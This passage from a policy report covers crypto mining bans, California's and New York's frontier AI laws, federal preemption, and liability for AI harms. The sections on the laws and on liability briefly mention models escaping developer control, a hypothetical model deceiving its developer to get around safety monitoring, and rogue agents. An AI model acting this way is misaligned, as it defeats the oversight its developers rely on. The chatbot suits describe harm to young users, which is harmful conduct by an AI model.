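Cryptocurrency mining is the closest of these precedents to AI computing, because it also uses specialised chips and a great deal of electricity to earn revenue. In Bitcoin and similar currencies, computers compete to solve puzzles and the winner receives newly created coins, a method called proof-of-work. The puzzles get harder as more machines join, so electricity use grows too.

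The law Governor Kathy Hochul signed in November 2022 was narrow. New York State Assembly's *NY A07389* (2021) barred the state for two years from issuing new air permits to power plants that burned carbon-based fuel and supplied a cryptocurrency mining operation on site. Miners who bought electricity from the grid could carry on and expand. Plants that already supplied miners could renew their permits if the mining would not use more power.

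The law had almost no effect. It left alone the only two plants in the state running on this model, Greenidge on Seneca Lake and Digihost in North Tonawanda. Companies could have revived several dozen mothballed plants, but *New York's cryptomining law spotlights industry's massive energy use, greenhouse gas emissions* (2022) judged this highly unlikely in the poor market of the time, "with or without a moratorium".

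Its more important provision seemed to be an environmental study, which the state had to finish within a year. Earthjustice's *New York State Cryptomining Moratorium Expires in One Month* (2024) complained that the study was still incomplete a month before the moratorium ran out in November 2024. A draft came out in the summer of 2025, months after the moratorium had ended. Arnold & Porter's *Cryptic No More* (2025) reports that officials identified 11 mining operations but could not confirm which of them used proof-of-work, because miners did not have to report their electricity demand. Assuming that all did and ran at full capacity, officials estimated their emissions at three million tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent a year. The draft's policy options included an outright ban.

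New York's data centre order also ties a pause to a study, but unlike the mining law, it has no fixed end date. The mining study ran late, so the pause expired before it was finished. A similar delay would prolong the data centre pause.

Greenidge also shows that refusing a permit may do little to a site that is already operating. The state refused to renew the plant's air permit in 2022 because it conflicted with New York's climate law. Greenidge appealed and kept mining, and Gothamist's *Upstate NY groups demand Hochul stop delaying decision on Bitcoin gas plant* reports that Digihost was also running on an expired permit. An administrative decision in 2024 upheld the refusal, and the moratorium counted in the state's favour, according to Earthjustice's *Another Decision Upholds Denial of Cryptominer Greenidge Generation’s Air Permit*. The Climate Litigation Database's *Greenidge Generation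 LLC v. New York State Department of Environmental Conservation* records that a court later overturned the refusal. The two sides settled in November 2025, and Greenidge got a new permit that requires it to cut emissions. The company also had mining sites in three other states, according to Rochester Beacon's *DEC signs agreement with Greenidge, ends legal battle* (2025), so closing the New York plant might only have moved some of its machines to another state.

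### China's ban and where the miners went

China announced its crackdown in May 2021 and enforced it from June. In September, eleven government bodies issued a joint notice that banned new mining projects, ordered officials to phase out existing ones, and barred power companies and banks from serving miners. *China Regulates Virtual Currency "Mining" Activities* (China Justice Observer, 2021) explains that the notice also prohibited mining under the guise of a data centre. *China to tighten clampdown on virtual currency mining* (Xinhua, 2021) adds that the government would judge local officials partly on whether they kept new projects out. Few American governors could impose so many kinds of measures on an industry at once.

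The table gives each country's share of the computing power on the Bitcoin network. The 2021 and 2022 figures are from the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance at Cambridge University, which estimates where mining takes place from data that groups of miners report. They appear in Rauchs's *Geographic shift* (2021), Cambridge Judge Business School's *Bitcoin mining* (2022) and, for China before the ban, *Explaining Sustained Blockchain Decentralization with Quasi-Experiments* (2025). The 2026 figures, from Philpot's *Global Hashrate Heatmap Update* (2026), are from the mining services company Luxor, which uses a different method.

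| Country | Spring 2021 | August 2021 | January 2022 | Mid-2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 44% | 0% | 21% | 12% |
| United States | 17% | 35% | 38% | 37% |
| Kazakhstan | 8% | 18% | 13% | about 2% |
| Russia | 7% | 11% | 5% | 17% |

China's share had been shrinking well before the ban, from more than 75% in September 2019, but the ban still had a large and immediate effect. The whole network's computing power fell by 38% in June 2021, which Rauchs notes was roughly China's share at the time. Miners can disguise their location, but they cannot easily fake a fall in the worldwide total, so many machines really did stop.

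Many of the machines then moved. *The Geopolitics behind the Cryptocurrency Mining in Kazakhstan* (2023) describes trucks full of processors crossing the border and local mining companies getting repeated calls from Chinese owners looking for a new site. By late December the network had almost regained its earlier size, and in February 2022 it reached a record size. Kazakhstan soon had power cuts, and its government raised taxes on miners and pursued those who had not registered. Much of the growth was in the United States, where mining was already expanding.

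China's reported share of mining recovered just as quickly, from zero in August 2021 to 22% in September. Nobody could have built that much hidden capacity in a month. The Cambridge researchers think it more likely many miners had been operating covertly for some time behind foreign internet addresses, then became confident enough to use local ones. So the zero was probably never accurate, and some of the mining that seemed to have moved abroad over the summer had never left China.

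Ibañez, Ladda and colleagues (2024), in *The Unintended Carbon Consequences of Bitcoin Mining Bans*, explain why a ban in one country does little to reduce total mining. The network issues the same number of new coins however many machines are running. When Chinese miners switch off, everyone else's share of the reward rises, which draws in machines elsewhere until the extra profit is gone. The idle Chinese machines are well suited to fill the gap because they are easy to ship, need few staff and can run without a grid connection.

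In the formula for the share of an activity held back, the coverage of China's ban was about 44% of world mining. By January 2022, its bite was about a half, judging by the fall in China's share, and leakage was close to 100%. The ban held back more than a third of the world's mining in June 2021 but almost none by the end of the year. This estimate may slightly overstate leakage, because Bitcoin's price reached a record in November 2021 and would have attracted new machines anyway. Without the ban, the network might have passed its old size sooner.

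The ban seems to have worked against one of its stated aims, cutting carbon emissions. A study by the economist Alex de Vries and colleagues found that the share of renewable energy in mining fell from 42% in 2020 to 25% in August 2021, and that emissions from producing new coins rose by 17% (Fortune, 2022). Miners had left behind Chinese hydropower and often moved to places with dirtier coal.

Enforcement has not ended mining inside China either. In late 2025 a Reuters report carried by GulfBase (2025) put the country back in third place with 14% of world mining, and described miners exploiting cheap electricity and a data centre boom in energy-rich provinces. Philpot's figure for mid-2026 is lower, at 12%, partly because of enforcement in the Xinjiang region. But the network has grown so much that 12% is nearly three times the computing power China had in January 2022. Newer machines do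 need less electricity for the same work.

### How the cases compare with AI data centres

| Restraint | Coverage | Bite | Leakage | Durability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cambridge, gene splicing | Riskier experiments in one city | Probably small | Unmeasured | Seven months, then an ordinance |
| California, nuclear plants | All new reactors in the state | Unclear, since orders dried up nationally | Some imports of nuclear power | Decades |
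| New York, fracking | The whole state | Nearly total | Probably high, to Pennsylvania | Since 2014 |
| Denton, fracking | One city | Brief | Unmeasured | About seven months |
| New York, mining | New fossil-fuelled plants with mines on site | Close to zero | Little to move | Two years |
| China, mining | About 44% of world mining | Nearly total at first, then about half | Close to 100% within six months | Since 2021, with widespread evasion |

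The two long-lasting American restraints each covered a whole state and had the state government's support. Denton's ban failed even though its residents had voted for it. A town that bans data centres is in the same legal position as Denton, although the politics are now more favourable. The companies that Denton most wanted to stop could also claim rights under older rules, as is the case with many data centre moratoria.

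A large AI data centre is physically more like a nuclear plant than a Bitcoin mine. It takes years to plan and build, needs a great deal of power in one place, and depends on permits that a state can withhold. States are also freer to restrict data centres than California was to restrict nuclear plants in 1976, because no federal agency has exclusive control over the safety of data centres. A legislature that needed an economic reason could readily cite residents' existing complaints about electricity bills.

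Like cryptocurrency miners, though, AI developers can work anywhere with enough power, whereas gas companies have to drill where there is gas. Moving would still take a developer much longer than a miner, who can load the machines onto a truck. China's ban on mining worked for the few months that miners took to relocate, and a ban on AI training could work for a good deal longer. Training would also be harder to hide. China's covert miners survive by running small, scattered operations, sometimes off the grid, but training a frontier model usually takes a very large number of chips with fast connections between them.

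AI also lacks Bitcoin's fixed reward, so if a government blocks one company's data centre, its competitors do not automatically earn more. They may earn more indirectly, because a shortage of computing power raises the price of what remains and gives others a reason to build. This incentive is weaker than the one in Bitcoin mining, so leakage for AI is likely to be below the nearly 100% that followed the Chinese ban, though how far below is unknown.

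The gene-splicing case most resembles AI in how the alarm began, because some of the leading researchers in both fields raised it themselves. Cambridge could settle its dispute because a board of citizens could hear the evidence on a specific hazard and ask for specific precautions. A similar board could probably do the same for a data centre's noise or water use. It would find it much harder to decide whether the models inside were safe, and there is no equivalent of a P3 laboratory that would satisfy everyone.

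Crypto mines are also turning into AI data centres. Philpot reports that publicly traded mining companies have announced more than $70 billion in contracts for AI and other high-performance computing, because their sites already have land and power. Greenidge is also making the switch, and Misdary (2026), in *Upstate NY crypto mine seeks to become data center*, reports that the company has renamed itself Vulcan and asked for 200 megawatts from the grid, in addition to its 107-megawatt mine. Hochul's order applies to the "construction or expansion" of data centres, and in July the state's environmental agency would not say whether it covered Greenidge's project.

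## State laws on AI developers and federal preemption

A town's data centre ban or a state's fracking ban applies only within its borders. A state law that regulates the companies developing AI models can affect what they do far beyond the state, because they usually want customers in every state.

### How one state's rule reaches every customer

Suppose a state requires anyone who offers a large AI model to its residents to publish a safety plan. A developer based elsewhere can stop serving that state, build a separate product for it, or follow the rule for all its customers. Leaving California would mean giving up a market of about 39 million people. A separate product makes sense if the rule concerns something easy to switch off, such as a chatbot feature for children, but makes little sense for rules about training or testing, because the developer trains the model once, at great expense,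 and sells the same model everywhere. A safety plan posted online to comply with California's rule can also be read by people in other states.

The political scientist David Vogel named this the "California effect" in the 1990s, after the state's car emission standards. New York's law on AI developers relies on the same mechanism. It applies to models "developed, deployed, or operating" in the state, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, so a developer gains nothing by moving its headquarters to New Jersey. Such a law can therefore cover many developers, with few escaping it by relocating. The mechanism is weaker against a foreign developer that offers its model as a free download and has no office or assets in the United States, since it has little to lose by ignoring a fine.

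### What California and New York require

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, or SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. The text of the law, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), covers anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, including later fine-tuning. Most of the duties fall on "large frontier developers", which are those whose revenue exceeded $500 million in the previous year, counting affiliates. A large developer must:

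- publish a plan, which the Act calls a frontier AI framework, explaining how it assesses catastrophic risks, what it does about them and how it protects its models from theft;
- follow that plan, and publish its reasons within 30 days if it makes a material change;
- publish a summary of its risk assessments when it releases a new frontier model, or earlier;
- send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from using its models internally.

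A risk counts as catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must also contribute to the incident in a specified way, such as by giving expert help with a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control.

All frontier developers must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The Act also protects employees who work on these risks and report a danger. Only the state's attorney general can seek fines, which go up to $1 million per violation. The clause that sets the fines covers only large developers, so smaller ones face no fine for neglecting their duties.

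The same state senator, Scott Wiener, had taken a much stricter bill, SB 1047, through the legislature in 2024. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), that bill would have required developers to have safety protocols, and a way to shut the whole system down, before they began training. It would also have banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, required outside audits, and made the operators of large computing clusters check whether a customer intended to train a covered model.

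Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. He objected that the bill focused on the largest models regardless of whether anyone used them for something risky, while smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He then commissioned an expert report, and Wiener based SB 53 on it. The committee calls SB 53 "very light-touch". Before passing it, legislators dropped independent audits that would have started in 2030 and cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million.

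New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act became milder in much the same way. The legislature passed it in June 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after lawmakers agreed to amend it. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) quotes her complaint that the original imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity". She signed the amendments on 27 March 2026. National Law Review's *New York's RAISE Act* (2026) explains that they replaced a threshold based on the cost of compute with California's $500 million revenue test and lowered the penalties. The amendments also removed a ban on releasing models that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

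| | SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | SB 53 (since January 2026) | RAISE Act (from January 2027) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duties before training | Safety protocol and shutdown ability | None | None |
| Power to block a release | Ban on models with unreasonable risk | None | None |
| Outside audits | Required | Not required | Not required |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if life is in danger | 72 hours |
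| Maximum fine | 10% of the model's compute cost, then 30% | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million |

Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) finds that New York's final law closely tracks California's but differs in a few important ways. For example, New York's Department of Financial Services can write further rules, so the duties there could become stricter without another legislative vote. In California, a state department can only recommend that the legislature update the law's definitions. Illinois's legislature has since passed its own frontier model bill, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*.

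### How much these laws could slow a developer

Neither law forbids a training run, makes a developer wait, or lets an official block a release. Brookings' *What is California’s AI safety law* describes SB 53 as a way to gather evidence for later regulation without freezing the technology. A developer can publish the required report at the same time as the model. The extra work is probably small because, according to the Act, the major developers were already publishing safety frameworks voluntarily.

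The fines are small too. A $1 million fine is 0.2% of a year's revenue for a developer just above the revenue threshold, and negligible for the largest companies. Under SB 1047, a developer that spent $100 million on compute for a model could have been fined $10 million for a first offence and $30 million for a repeat.

The part of SB 53 most likely to delay AI development is the requirement that companies follow their own safety plans. If a company has promised not to release a model above some level of capability until certain safeguards are ready, breaking that promise is illegal. But the company writes the plan itself and can weaken it later if it publishes a justification. The threat of a fine also gives its lawyers a reason to keep the plan vague from the start.

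Coverage may also shrink as training becomes more efficient. The Assembly committee expected efficiency gains to reduce the compute needed for a dangerous model. A developer that reaches the same capability with fewer than 10²⁶ operations falls outside the definition and the duties, and the legislature would have to change the threshold to cover it.

Both laws therefore place almost no direct restraint on AI development. Their indirect effect could be larger, because the reports will give officials information they would otherwise have to get from company publicity or leaks. California must start publishing anonymised summaries of incidents in 2027. A summary describing a model that deceived its developer to get around safety monitoring might do more to bring about a strict law than anything else in SB 53.

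### How the federal government can override a state

The surest way to override state AI laws is an act of Congress. Federal law is supreme under the US Constitution, and a statute can expressly forbid state laws on a subject. Courts can also find that a state law conflicts with a federal law that does not expressly forbid it. Congress has not established federal control of AI comparable to the federal control of nuclear safety at issue in the 1983 case on California's moratorium. By its own terms, SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it, and it overrides any rules that California cities make about catastrophic AI risk.

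A federal agency can also displace state law, but only by using a power that Congress has given it.

Opponents can also challenge state AI laws in court. Courts strike down state laws that discriminate against interstate commerce or burden it too heavily, but a law can survive even if it mostly affects people in other states. In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the Supreme Court upheld a California ban on selling pork from tightly confined pigs, although nearly all the affected farms were outside the state. Free speech may be a more promising argument against a disclosure law. In 2024 a federal appeals court blocked parts of a California law that required social media companies to report how they defined and moderated categories such as hate speech. An AI company could similarly argue that a required safety plan forces it to state opinions about disputed risks, although a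 requirement to report test results should be easier for a state to defend.

Finally, the federal government can attach conditions to the money it gives states. Congress withheld some highway funding from states that let people under 21 buy alcohol, and the Supreme Court upheld this in 1987. The conditions have to be clear and related to the purpose of the money. A president who adds a condition without Congress's approval has a much weaker legal case.

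### The attempts since 2025

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years, without setting federal rules in their place. Senators tried tying the freeze to broadband funding, but on 1 July the Senate voted 99–1 to remove it. Newsom signed SB 53 three months later.

President Trump then tried to act without Congress. His executive order of 11 December 2025 called for a "minimally burdensome national standard" in place of "50 discordant State ones", as quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). According to Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026), the order directed the attorney general to create a task force with the sole job of contesting the states' laws on AI. A state whose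 AI laws were "onerous" would also lose its eligibility for some federal broadband money. Alan Butler, who runs the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), replied that a president has no authority to eliminate state laws. Hochul signed the RAISE Act eight days after the order.

Colorado retreated from a broad 2024 law meant to prevent AI systems from discriminating in decisions such as hiring. Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department both sued, and on 14 May 2026, before any court had ruled, Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement based mainly on giving people notice. EPIC said the replacement removed many important safety and testing requirements. The lawsuits probably weren't the only reason for the change, because Polis had doubts about the original law when he signed it and the legislature had already postponed it.

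On 1 July the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) sought comments on a policy statement that would treat laws like Colorado's as preempted wherever they conflict with a federal regulatory scheme. EPIC argues that the agency lacks this power as well. In late November, Broadband Breakfast was still asking whether the task force or the FTC's theory would lead to a court ruling before Congress wrote a statute.

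In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a 269-page draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, the first serious attempt to replace state laws with federal duties. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that it would have displaced state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years, but not laws on how people use them. Similar federal requirements would have replaced the frontier laws in California, New York and Illinois. Brad Carson, who heads the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation, objected that the draft turned a floor on state legislation into a federal ceiling. The House Democratic Commission on AI opposed it within hours, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act*.

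Seven weeks later the sponsors introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act. It would preempt state requirements on developers for transparency about catastrophic risk, outside auditing, and incident reporting. In exchange, the federal duties would go well beyond California's. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, large developers would need an annual independent audit, and fines could reach $1 million per violation per day. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one up to 90, and renewal would require a new finding of danger.

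Neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act contains a power like that, so this form of preemption could increase legal restraint on AI. The sponsors do not present the bill as a way to slow AI development. Trahan promises to protect the public "without slowing the innovation that keeps America competitive" in the announcement from the Office of Congressman Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). The advocacy group Public Knowledge, which had opposed the June draft, endorsed the new bill, according to Capitol Releases. In *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, Carson's group, Americans for Responsible Innovation, judged the bill an improvement but still objected to the preemption and to the lack of a channel for whistleblowers.

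The bill went to two committees on 23 July (LegiScan, *US HB9925*, 2026). House committees approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the floor by mid-September (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026).

Democrats then won control of both chambers from January 2027. On 19 November Trahan called for "floor preemption", under which a federal law would override weaker state laws but leave more protective ones in force. This would address Carson's complaint about a ceiling, but someone would have to decide which laws are more protective. For example, New York's 72-hour deadline is stricter than California's usual 15 days, but California's 24-hour rule for emergencies is stricter than either. Trump also remains president until January 2029, so a bill needs either his signature or two-thirds of both chambers. The essay *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*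 (2026) predicts that the election could bring a federal standard but will not end the patchwork of state laws.

### One national rule or many

The usual argument for a single national rule is that a company serving the whole country may otherwise bear the costs of tracking fifty sets of definitions, deadlines and regulators. For frontier models, this burden is still mostly a prediction, because New York rewrote its law to match California's and both states exempt smaller companies from most of the duties. The argument is stronger for AI law in general, because states regulate hiring tools, chatbots and much else in different ways.

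The California effect also faces a democratic objection. Californians are about an eighth of the American population, yet their legislature can set terms for a product used nationwide. If a state rule delayed a useful model, people in the other 49 states would also have to wait, without having had a vote. But the benefits cross state borders too. A safeguard against AI-assisted bioweapons protects people everywhere, so each state can avoid the political trouble of passing one and still benefit if another state acts. As a result, too few states may act.

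Supporters of state laws argue that states act faster than Congress. Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024 and signed SB 53 exactly a year later, while Congress has yet to pass any comparable law. States can also try different rules, and legislators elsewhere can copy the ones that work. Above all, preemption can remove state rules without replacing them, as the 2025 freeze would have done.

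Even a good federal law may fail if the administration doesn't enforce it. Trahan and Obernolte propose letting state attorneys general enforce the national standard alongside the federal government. The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan (2026) compares this approach to the Clean Air Act. It would help if the federal government neglected enforcement, but not if the standard itself were weak. For cars, the Clean Air Act also let one state write its own stricter standard.

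### California's car emission standards

California began regulating car exhaust in the 1960s, before the federal government did, because of smog in Los Angeles. When Congress barred states from setting their own standards for new cars in 1967, it made an exception for California, which can apply for a waiver. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) must grant the waiver unless it finds one of a few specified faults. Since 1977 other states have been able to adopt California's standards but not set their own. This compromise allows some experimentation while limiting carmakers to at most two sets of rules.

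More than a dozen states adopted at least some of California's standards, and federal regulators often followed later. In 2019, Ford, Honda, BMW and Volkswagen agreed with California to reduce emissions from the cars they sold nationwide, while the first Trump administration was moving to withdraw the state's permission to regulate greenhouse gases from cars.

The status of the greenhouse gas waiver changed with the party in the White House. The EPA refused it in 2008, granted it in 2009, withdrew it in 2019 and restored it in 2022. In December 2024 it also approved a rule, which eleven other states had adopted, that would end sales of new petrol-only cars by 2035.

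Congress cancelled that approval in 2025, along with two others for trucks. It used the Congressional Review Act, which lets a simple majority in each chamber overturn a recent agency rule with the president's signature. The Government Accountability Office and the Senate's parliamentarian had concluded that the Act did not apply to waivers, but the Senate passed the resolutions anyway, voting 51–44 on the one for the 2035 rule. Trump signed the resolutions on 12 June, and California and ten other states sued the same day. California cannot enforce the three rules unless a court sets the resolutions aside, and the EPA may not approve substantially similar ones without a new act of Congress. The resolutions left the state's older waivers in place.

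The fate of California's car standards is discouraging for anyone who hopes to slow AI through state law. A federal statute had explicitly protected the state's standards for nearly sixty years, and carmakers had designed products around them, yet Congress overrode the newest ones in a few weeks. SB 53 and the RAISE Act have no such protection. They have survived so far partly because they require little of AI developers, who mainly have to publish documents, whereas carmakers would have had to change what they sold. A state law that delayed the release of a model would give the industry a much stronger reason to ask Congress to override it.

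## Liability and insurance for harm done by AI

California can fine a large AI developer up to $1 million for each breach of its frontier AI law, but a jury can order the same company to pay far more in damages. Victims can also sue without waiting for a legislature to act. The Trump administration says it prefers liability to other restraints. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress in September 2026 that making creators liable is the "best way to guarantee safety" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*).

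### How damages change a developer's choices

How strongly the prospect of damages restrains a company depends on the legal rule.

Under negligence, a company pays only if it failed to take reasonable care and that failure caused the harm. The American judge Learned Hand gave a formula for reasonable care in 1947, in a case about a barge that broke loose in New York harbour. The law requires a precaution when

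B < P × L

where B is the cost of the precaution, P is the probability of the harm it would prevent and L is the size of that harm. Suppose a filter would remove a 1% chance that a model does $500 million of damage. The expected harm is $5 million, so a developer that leaves out a $2 million filter is negligent. If the filter costs $8 million, the developer can leave it out and owe nothing, even if the damage then happens.

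Under strict liability, a company pays for the harm it causes no matter how careful it was. Courts traditionally apply this rule to abnormally dangerous activities, such as blasting with explosives.

Both rules give the developer a reason to buy the $2 million filter. They differ in who pays for the harm that remains after every worthwhile precaution. Suppose a model would earn $30 million in profit but cause an expected $50 million of harm to other people, even with all reasonable care. Under negligence, a careful developer pays for none of that harm and releases the model. Under strict liability, it expects to lose $20 million, so it shelves the model or waits until it can make it safer. Negligence therefore mostly slows careless developers, but strict liability can slow careful ones too.

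This difference matters most for AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision and sometimes do things that nobody asked for. The lawyer Donald Hawthorne suggests in *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue* that negligence may be the wrong framework for rogue agents if reasonable care cannot remove the risk to outsiders. The argument against strict liability is that a developer would pay for all the harm its model does but collect only part of the benefit. If the same model saved its users $200 million that they never paid the developer for, shelving it would be a loss to society.

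Product liability makes manufacturers and sellers pay for injuries from defective products. The defect can be a manufacturing fault, an unsafe design or a missing warning. Many American courts judge a design by asking whether the maker could have used a reasonable, safer alternative. This is close to asking whether the maker was negligent, even though lawyers often describe product liability as strict. Courts developed these rules for physical goods. The Future of Life Institute's *Frontier AI Products Liability Act* (2026), a model bill for state legislatures from a group that campaigns on AI risk, says the rules have given inconsistent results for software and AI.

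### Why a catastrophe deters less than it should

All of these rules assume that the developer can pay. Suppose a release carries a 1% chance of $100 billion in harm. The expected harm is $1 billion, so the developer should spend $500 million on a precaution that removes the risk. But if the developer is worth only $20 billion, it cannot lose more than that, and its expected payment is $200 million. It saves $300 million by skipping the precaution. Moving from negligence to strict liability does not help, because the developer's assets limit what it can pay under either rule.

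The largest AI developers are worth far more than $20 billion. Investors valued OpenAI at $500 billion in October 2025, so in theory it could have paid for a $100 billion disaster. But most of that value is expected future profit, and a disaster caused by the company's own model would probably destroy much of it just when victims were claiming compensation.

Ability to pay is one of four factors Shavell used to compare liability with regulation. When applied to AI, the factors lead to different conclusions for ordinary injuries and catastrophes.

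| Factor | A chatbot injures its user | A model contributes to a catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Who knows more about the risk | The developer, from its tests and chat logs | The developer, though nobody knows much |
| Ability to pay | Usually enough | Probably a fraction of the harm |
| Chance of escaping suit | Fairly low if the chat logs survive | High if nobody can trace the harm to one model |
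| Cost of running the system | Courts act only after an injury | A regulator must watch all the time, but has few developers to watch |

The factors mostly favour liability for ordinary injuries, but less so when many people each suffer a small loss. If a hiring tool wrongly rejects thousands of applicants, few will find out, and hardly any will have lost enough to justify hiring a lawyer.

For catastrophes, the limits on what developers can pay and on tracing the harm favour regulation, as does the low cost of supervising a handful of companies. The best remaining argument for liability is that a developer's staff may know of a danger no regulator has thought of, and liability gives the company a reason to act on it. Another model bill from the Future of Life Institute, Tsalidis's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026), would impose strict liability on frontier developers by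 classing catastrophic harm from their models as the result of an ultra-hazardous activity. Its rationale is that no victim or business customer could absorb or insure against such a loss. That is a good reason to make the developer liable, but the developer may not be able to cover the loss either.

### Suits over injuries and deaths

Most of the prominent injury suits so far concern chatbots and suicide. Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies in 2024 after the death of her 14-year-old son, who had spent months talking to one of its chatbots. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let most of her claims go ahead. The judge treated the app as a product, at least for claims about its design, and declined at that stage to hold that the chatbot's output was protected speech. UIC Law Library's *AI as a Product* cites the ruling as a sign that courts are starting to apply product liability to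 AI. Character Technologies and its co-defendant Google agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided whether the design was defective.

In *Raine v. OpenAI*, the parents of a 16-year-old who died in April 2025 allege that OpenAI cut short the safety testing of its model GPT-4o to release it before a rival. In its answer that November, OpenAI denied responsibility, blamed misuse of ChatGPT, and said that the chatbot had repeatedly directed the boy to seek help. If juries accepted claims like this, a shortened test would become evidence of negligence, and a company's lawyers would have a reason to oppose rushed releases.

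Tech Justice Law (2026), a legal group that represents families, filed three more suits against OpenAI in October 2026, one of them over the death of a 15-year-old. Eight state attorneys general sued the company the same week. Their separate but coordinated complaints share long passages, and many of the accusations resemble those that Meta settled in August, as Bernard and Hendrix (2026) explain in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*. State suits may be a bigger threat than private ones, because an attorney general can usually seek penalties under consumer protection law without proving what caused a particular death.

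These suits have probably changed some products. OpenAI introduced parental controls about a month after the Raines sued, and in late 2025 Character Technologies stopped under-18s from having open-ended conversations with its chatbots. Regulators and senators were pressing both companies at the time, so the changes can't be credited to the suits alone. The changes applied to features for young users and did not require either company to delay a more capable model.

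People harmed by a product they never used have a harder case. A widow whose husband died in the 2025 shooting at Florida State University says ChatGPT helped the gunman plan it. OpenAI replied that it could not have known what the gunman intended and had no duty to warn, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. The company has also invoked free speech as a defence. Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit* reports that the widow disputes this. The outcome matters for larger harms too, because nearly all the victims of an AI-assisted attack would be strangers to the developer.

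A German court ruled in June 2026 that Google is liable for the summaries its AI writes in search results. Google argued that users could check the answers themselves. The court rejected this argument and treated the summaries as an expression of Google's own business, according to the security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) in *AI and Liability*.

### Suits over training data

Copyright suits bear more directly on the development of a model because they concern the material used to train it. In June 2025 William Alsup, a federal judge in California, decided part of a suit that authors had brought against Anthropic. He held that training a model on books was fair use, an exception that allows some uses of copyrighted work without permission, but that downloading millions of pirated books to build a permanent library was not.

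Anthropic settled for $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 for each of roughly 500,000 books. American law allows up to $150,000 per work for wilful infringement, so damages could have reached about $75 billion, which helps explain why the company did not risk a trial. The settlement still came to less than 1% of the $183 billion at which investors had just valued Anthropic. It required the company to destroy the pirated files but not to withdraw or retrain any model.

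The case therefore changed how a developer should acquire books more than whether it can train on them. Anthropic had started buying and scanning printed books before the ruling. Two days after Alsup's decision, another judge in the same district ruled for Meta in a similar case, but suggested that authors might win with better evidence that AI-written books were harming their sales.

Music is the clearest example of a change in training. After the major record labels sued the song-generator companies Suno and Udio, each company reached a deal with one of the labels in late 2025 and promised new models trained on licensed music. Suno agreed to retire its existing models once the licensed ones were ready. The labels had a lot of leverage because a few labels own much of the world's recorded music and the generators compete with it directly.

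The cost of defending a lawsuit can also force a small company to close before any final ruling. Ross Intelligence, which was building an AI tool for legal research, closed in 2021 because it could not afford to keep defending a copyright suit by Thomson Reuters. A court rejected its fair use defence four years later. Companies with billions of dollars can settle and stay in business, so copyright law may restrain new entrants more than frontier developers.

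Congress could make the effect much larger. A bill by Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would bar AI companies from training on copyrighted works without consent and let creators sue, according to *Hawley, Blumenthal Unveil Bipartisan Bill Empowering Working Americans to Sue Big Tech*, from Hawley's office. A developer would then need permission for a large share of its training text or have to do without it.

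### New liability laws in Europe and Congress

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It makes clear that software, including AI, is a product. A person who suffers injury, medically recognised psychological harm, property damage or loss of data can claim compensation without proving that the manufacturer was careless.

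The directive also makes AI cases easier to prove. A court can order a company to disclose evidence. If technical complexity makes a case excessively difficult to prove, the court can presume that the product was defective or that the defect caused the harm, as long as the claimant shows that this is likely.

The directive does not apply to free, open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. Manufacturers can also generally escape liability by proving that the science of the time could not have revealed the defect. An AI developer could use this defence if its model did something that no existing test would have predicted.

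A second European law, the AI Liability Directive, would have helped people whose claims depend on fault, including some claims that product law doesn't cover, such as those for discrimination. The European Commission proposed the directive in 2022 and announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement.

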